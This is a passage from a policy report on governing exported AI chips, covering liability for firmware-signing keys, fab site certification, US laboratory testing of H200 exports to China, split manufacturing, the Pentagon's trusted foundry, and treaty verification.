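Joint duties would let Commerce pursue the cloud company, the design partner or both. This is useful when one of them is hard to reach from Washington, as MediaTek or Alchip might be. It also discourages a partner from ignoring a problem it has noticed. But each company could assume that the other has checked the test floor. The liability might also be too much for a smaller design house, which may earn only a modest fee on a chip worth billions to its customer. Companies as large as Broadcom could absorb that risk, so joint duties might push even more of the work toward them.

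The third option is to put the duty on whoever holds the firmware-signing key. This closely matches the duty to practical control, because only the key holder can add a location check to chips already in use, repair it, or remove it with a single signed file. The test also works for chips that are never sold and for any number of layout partners.

A rule that makes the holder of the firmware signing key responsible also has gaps. A chip can have several signing keys if a licensor signs the firmware for its own block, so the rule would have to specify the key that controls the governance feature. The holder could transfer that key to a shell company. A chip that accepted unsigned firmware would have no key holder, so the rule would reward the least secure design. And the key holder can't repair a bad circuit or replace a device key that leaked at the test site.

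It seems best to make one firm responsible for each chip model and give its partners narrower duties, such as keeping accurate records and reporting leaks. The responsible firm would have to hold the relevant signing key and have a contractual right to the layout, the wafer counts and the key-loading logs. For most of the chips described here, that firm would be the cloud company, which is usually American and large enough to pay a fine. Commerce could probably make this choice in its own rules, because the June draft leaves open who must act.

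## Checking a fab without owning it

A cloud company that answers for its chips can demand wafer counts and key-loading logs by contract, but the foundry and the test house write those records themselves. Anyone who doubts the records has four main options short of controlling the fab:

| Option | What it checks | Who pays | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site certification | Locks, networks, staff and record-keeping at a fab or test site | The site, often because a customer wants it | When the site's own managers or government are cheating |
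| Testing before export | Whether finished chips perform as the exporter declared | Presumably the exporter | When a hidden change stays inactive during the test |
| Samples for a government laboratory | Whether the circuits match the layout | The government, unless a rule makes the designer supply the chips | When the laboratory has no layout, or the foundry picks the samples |
| Split manufacturing | Nothing directly, but it keeps the full design from the first fab | Whoever wants the second fab | When the first fab works out the missing wiring, or the second fab cheats |

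### Certificates from Bonn and Paris

Common Criteria is an international standard for judging the security of products such as smart-card chips. Evaluators must also inspect the factory, because someone there could steal or alter a well-designed chip. Site certification lets a fab go through this inspection once and reuse the result for many customers' products. The fab writes a document listing what it protects and against whom. An approved laboratory audits the site against that document, then a government agency reviews the audit and issues a certificate that lasts about two years.

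Most of the certificates described here come from BSI, Germany's information security agency, or its French counterpart, ANSSI. TSMC says BSI had certified ten of its fabs by February 2024, including Fab 18A and Fab 18B, at its main site for 5- and 3-nanometer-class chips, and an advanced packaging plant. BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2024) covered that company's German plant until May 15, 2026. BSI's *United Microelectronics Corporation Headquarters and Fab12A* (2025) covers wafer production and testing in Taiwan until May 2027. Packaging contractors are also certified, and ANSSI's *UTAC USG3 Singapore* (2025) covers a plant that adds solder bumps to wafers.

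The cost is small for the chip industry. According to Evertiq, GlobalFoundries spent single-digit millions of euros over two years to upgrade security and computer systems at Dresden, and its customer NXP was a key driver of the certification.

*Site Security Target of Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited* (Fei, 2025) gives a detailed public account of what an audit covers at two fabs in Wuxi, China. It lists seven threats: an opportunistic thief, a professional burglar, a hacker, an accidental mix-up, staff or contractors who get into areas closed to them, an employee bribed or extorted by an outsider, and an attack on a shipment. The fabs respond with guards, alarms, separate networks, background checks and encrypted design files. Under a "zero balance" policy, they trace every sensitive item, including defective ones, and either an automated system or two employees must confirm each handover.

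These measures would help against an employee who edits a layout file or steals spare dies. But Fei's list of threats does not include Hua Hong's management or the Chinese government. If managers ordered a second, altered mask, the same procedures could track the altered wafers as carefully as the unaltered ones. The audit also doesn't compare finished chips with their layouts.

ANSSI (2025) certified the two fabs in November, after a French laboratory evaluated them at Hua Hong's request and perhaps at its expense. ANSSI considers the sites suitable for making products up to EAL6, the second-highest of the standard's seven assurance levels, but adds that a certificate is not a recommendation. BSI likewise does not warrant the Dresden site.

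Commerce could require that AI chips with governance features come only from certified sites, which would cost TSMC little because it already has the certificates. Commerce would have to decide for itself how far to rely on them. A mostly European agreement recognizes product certificates up to EAL7, but the wider agreement that includes the United States recognizes them only up to EAL2.

### An American laboratory for H200s

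The H200 sales to China show how a government can bring chips onto its own soil for inspection without involving the fab. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from any other country, so an H200 packaged in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first.

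There, an independent laboratory must review every shipment, though it may test a representative sample that it picks from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal beyond its testing fees. It confirms that the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, speed of outside connections, and amount of memory in the package are no higher than the exporter declared. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason.

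The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the rule doesn't specify a security test. It does require the laboratory to confirm the "technical capabilities and functions" in the license application, and the four figures are only examples of these. If BIS made Nvidia list a location check among those functions, the laboratory would presumably have to test it. That test could miss a hidden bypass, as could any test of how a chip behaves.

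The arrangement has been used little so far. In July the BIS head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its US license, but had to keep most outside mainland China.

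Testing the chip also doesn't vet the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes approved buyers with empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. An independent laboratory can't make up for a rushed agency review, since the agency decides what the laboratory tests and who may buy.

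### Opening a few chips

To find altered circuits, a government laboratory needs electron microscopes, the designer's layout file and chips that the foundry did not choose. The chips are relatively cheap, since even 300 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $9 million. Microscope time would probably limit inspectors to a few whole dies of each new GPU design, which is enough to detect only changes made in the mask.

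Inspectors should take the chips from distributors or data centers. Getting the layout may be harder, because Nvidia would have to hand over its most valuable file, and TSMC might object because the file also reveals TSMC's standard cells. A US agency could probably settle this with secrecy agreements, but a Chinese laboratory would be much less likely to get the file.

### Two fabs for one chip

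Split manufacturing is meant to make tampering harder. One fab prints the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a second, more trusted fab adds the upper layers. The first fab needs the most advanced machines but never receives the complete wiring plan, so it has more trouble finding the circuit that checks firmware signatures. It also can't make extra working chips alone, because they would lack the upper wiring.

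In 2018, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a research organization near Washington, compared five main options for the Pentagon for maintaining a supply of trusted advanced chips. It recommended split manufacturing as a backup to the Pentagon's single trusted fab. A major advantage was that the method works with any first fab. The institute later complained that the Pentagon had not followed all of its advice and was in a more precarious position than in 2015.

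The protection is partial. Design software puts connected gates close together, so the first fab can guess many of the missing wires. Once the chip is on sale, the first fab can buy one, photograph the upper layers and alter later wafers. If it has found the right transistors, it can also change their doping without the whole design. The second fab sees more of the design than the first and could tamper with the upper wiring.

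For a GPU, the practical problems may be worse. The wafers would have to travel between two companies whose machines must line up layers to within nanometers, and when a chip failed, each company could blame the other. Nvidia would lose chips and time as a result. A small chip, such as a separate guarantee processor, would be a better candidate.

### The Pentagon's trusted foundry

The US Department of Defense has spent more than two decades trying to get reliable chips from fabs it doesn't own. *Trusted Chips*, a white paper by Andreas Schumacher for the think tank CSIS, dates the Trusted Foundry Program to 2003. IBM was the main supplier. From 2004 it made small runs of specialized chips for the Pentagon and the NSA at fabs in New York and Vermont, under a ten-year contract initially worth more than $600 million, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *DOD, NSA Enter A New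 World Order*.

Besides security, the program gave the Pentagon guaranteed access to advanced production. The Pentagon paid for this access because, as the National Academies explain, military orders are too small to compete with those of commercial customers. The Pentagon also accredited other companies, but GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that only IBM offered leading-edge technology that met the Pentagon's needs.

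IBM announced in October 2014 that it would transfer its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States, and the transfer was complete by July 2015. GAO considered the Pentagon's continued access to the technology uncertain, and blamed the Pentagon for not pursuing alternatives when its own advisers first raised the problem. At a U.S. House hearing, a lawmaker complained that the Pentagon had not produced a strategy for secure chips until 2009, and then only because Congress had passed a law about it.

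The fabs also fell behind. In July 2017 the Pentagon still had only one trusted fab, which could make nothing finer than 32 nanometers (Merritt, 2017, *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*). TSMC was already making 10-nanometer chips for Apple. The Pentagon hoped to make any foundry a trusted source and to have several leading-edge fabs available by 2019. Instead, GlobalFoundries, which ran the trusted fab, stopped developing a 7-nanometer process in 2018, so that fab could never have made an H100.

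The Pentagon kept GlobalFoundries as a supplier anyway. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* describes the third consecutive ten-year contract. It is worth $310 million a year, about five times the initial annual value of IBM's contract, without adjusting for inflation. Schumacher counted 82 accredited suppliers in early 2024, of which 16 offered foundry services. Accreditation shows that a plant can keep secrets and control its production, but not that its process is advanced.

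A trusted fab for AI chips would face the same difficulty, but worse. The Pentagon can use older processes for many weapons, but a GPU several generations behind would lose most of its customers. Trusted status would therefore be useful only at the leading fabs, which depend on commercial orders.

### Measured assurance

Under the Pentagon's newer approach, quantifiable assurance, engineers buy from ordinary commercial fabs, collect evidence about how a chip was designed, made and tested, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Fabs don't need special accreditation, but someone has to define what counts as enough evidence.

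The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found plans, funding, a coordination center and designated laboratories, but the responsible office had fallen behind on supply-chain and security standards that the law required by January 1, 2021. The full report is not public, so outsiders can't see how well the laboratories were doing.

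Congress then ordered a review, and a panel of 27 experts reported in August 2023. They recommended three kinds of extra protection on top of commercial production, according to ExecutiveGov. Quantifiable assurance was for parts that needed stronger protection against alteration. The Trusted Foundry was for classified chips, and Aviation Today (2023) describes its job as preventing the disclosure of classified information. A third set of procedures was for chips under export controls.

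A location check needs unaltered circuits but not a secret layout, so under the panel's division, a governance feature calls for quantifiable assurance rather than a trusted fab. This suits AI chips well because engineers can apply quantifiable assurance at TSMC.

In 2026 the Pentagon is using both approaches. The GlobalFoundries contract has years to run, and NCMS, a manufacturing research consortium, describes a Department of War (the department's newer name) project to prepare another American foundry for eventual trusted status, for radiation-resistant chips. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Management of Its National Network for Microelectronics* (2026), opened in January, concerns a research network, not chip assurance. Quantifiable assurance is a sensible plan, but no public audit appears to have tested whether it can find a hidden change in a leading-edge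 chip, so its detection rate is unknown.

### What would satisfy Commerce

How much checking is enough depends on who has to believe the result. Schumacher suggests that an export control agency might be content with 95% compliance, while critical defense systems could require more. The Commerce Department could therefore accept a feature that fails occasionally, as long as smugglers can't make it fail at will.

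Schumacher doubts that trusted chips have much to do with export controls, because he thinks trust matters for imported chips, while export controls are meant to keep chips from adversaries. This is right for controls that end at the border. But a location check has to keep working after the chip is exported, and Commerce would be relying on the chip much as a buyer does.

Nvidia and TSMC could provide most of the evidence Commerce needs. TSMC says it completed security questionnaires from 21 customers in 2023 and passed security reviews by six. Commerce could ask for the results of Nvidia's own reviews, require site certificates, have a laboratory test the feature before export, and open a few dies of each new design. A dishonest foundry might still get past all four checks, but Commerce can probably tolerate that risk because TSMC would gain little from tampering.

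### Nvidia's summons in Beijing

A foreign buyer may see the same companies very differently. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker GPU designed to comply with US export limits. The US government had agreed about two weeks earlier to let H20 sales to China resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the alleged backdoors and submit supporting documents.

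Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 had one. China also had a commercial motive for raising the concern, since doubts about Nvidia help Huawei. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the H20 has a backdoor. It shows that the proposal for a location check was enough to make a foreign government question chips that nobody had ordered Nvidia to change.

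Nvidia had no good way to prove its denial. Showing the regulator its firmware would have revealed nothing about the circuits, and an attestation relies on keys and reference values from Nvidia itself. TSMC's German certificates wouldn't have helped, since they cover security against break-ins and bribed staff. The American test before export may even make matters worse from Beijing's point of view, because it gives Americans another chance to handle the chips.

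The best approach for a location check is to make it simple enough that suspicious buyers can examine most of it themselves. If Nvidia published the protocol, a Chinese cloud company could record every message, confirm that the GPU sent only short signed replies, and block all other traffic. It couldn't rule out a hidden circuit that responded to a secret trigger, but any imported processor carries that risk, with or without a mandate.

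Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips again after the dispute, taking delivery of H200s. But their government allowed those chips in case by case, and by then Chinese-made processors dominated the market, James reported. A buyer with an alternative can refuse a chip it distrusts, even if the seller's side has certified it.

### Evidence for a treaty

Two governments that agreed to limit their AI development would need further checks, because each would depend on limits built into chips that the other had designed or made. If the United States relied on reports from Huawei's chips, it would need evidence from a fab that answers to the Chinese government. China would have the same problem with chips designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC.

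In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume the opponent is a state with plenty of money and skill. They describe two ways to track AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Or the chips could report their own locations, but they would need better protection against tampering than they have now.

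Both methods need a reliable starting count, which could come from declarations and inspections or from monitoring the fabs. Monitors using cameras and counts then mainly have to make sure that no chips leave the fab unrecorded, while self-reporting chips also require someone to confirm that the fab built the feature correctly. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. That is a strong reason for rival governments to begin with inspectors, since inspectors don't have to trust what a chip reports.

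Access is politically difficult, though, and becomes more so as the number of sites grows. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. The agreement would start with a unique ID for each chip and a central registry, then add a chain of custody and random audits, and only after that on-chip features. Belfield also describes domestic rules under which inspectors might check data centers for tampering with the chips' secure enclaves or location tracking.

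Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. Monitors could therefore cover most advanced production by watching a small number of plants. This would help them count wafers much more than find altered circuits. Belfield accepts that building institutions to do this monitoring may take decades.

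Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programs, which can cover chip production as well as AI development. How much these would reveal depends on how many people know about a violation. A secret fab or the diversion of thousands of GPUs would involve many workers, any of whom might talk. But a single engineer could swap two cells in a layout file, and nobody else might know.

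To look for hidden changes, the two sides could let inspectors pick random chips from each other's data centers and open them in front of both parties. The inspectors would have to compare the chips with layouts that neither country wants to reveal, perhaps on computers that never leave a jointly guarded room. Nobody appears to have tried this with an advanced chip. The flexHEG proposal to use three guarantee processors, each from a different manufacturer, would avoid some of the problem because a processor from one dishonest fab could not outvote the other two.

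The French laboratory that evaluated Hua Hong's fabs set a useful precedent by working in China under a French government scheme. Hua Hong invited the laboratory and wrote the list of threats, so the evaluation was far from a treaty inspection. But it shows that a Chinese foundry can open its production areas to foreign auditors and still keep its customers' secrets, at least when it wants the certificate.

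### What a fab in Arizona would add

American fabs seem to avoid much of this problem. TSMC committed $65 billion to its first three in Arizona and pledged another $100 billion for further plants. By January 2026 it had begun building the third and was applying for permits for a fourth and for an advanced packaging plant, according to Focus Taiwan. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports that two packaging plants should open by 2028. Dies made in Arizona would then no longer need to be flown to Taiwan for packaging.

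If a fab is in the United States, American officials could arrive unannounced without asking another government. A court could order TSMC to hand over mask files and access logs, and employees who lied to investigators could go to prison. Inspectors could also pull wafers partway through production, when the lowest layers are still exposed and easier to photograph than in a finished chip. The Pentagon's experience suggests that a US plant is also harder for a foreign government to cut off in a crisis.

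These legal powers don't by themselves reveal a hidden change. Two swapped cells are as hard to spot in a chip made in Phoenix as in one made in Tainan. If the Phoenix fab's masks came from Taiwan, they would include any alteration made there. A bribed engineer could work at either fab. The law helps most once inspectors suspect something, because they can then seize records and question people.

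A fab's location doesn't determine who controls it. IBM's trusted fabs in New York and Vermont passed to a foreign-owned company. A rule that trusted only American fabs would also exclude more than two-thirds of TSMC's most advanced capacity. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reports that about 30% of that capacity will eventually be in Arizona.

A buyer in China, by contrast, would trust a chip less if it were made in the United States. The Cyberspace Administration suspected Nvidia of building in functions that American politicians wanted, and those politicians could more easily command a fab under American law. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors would have to visit the Arizona site like any other.
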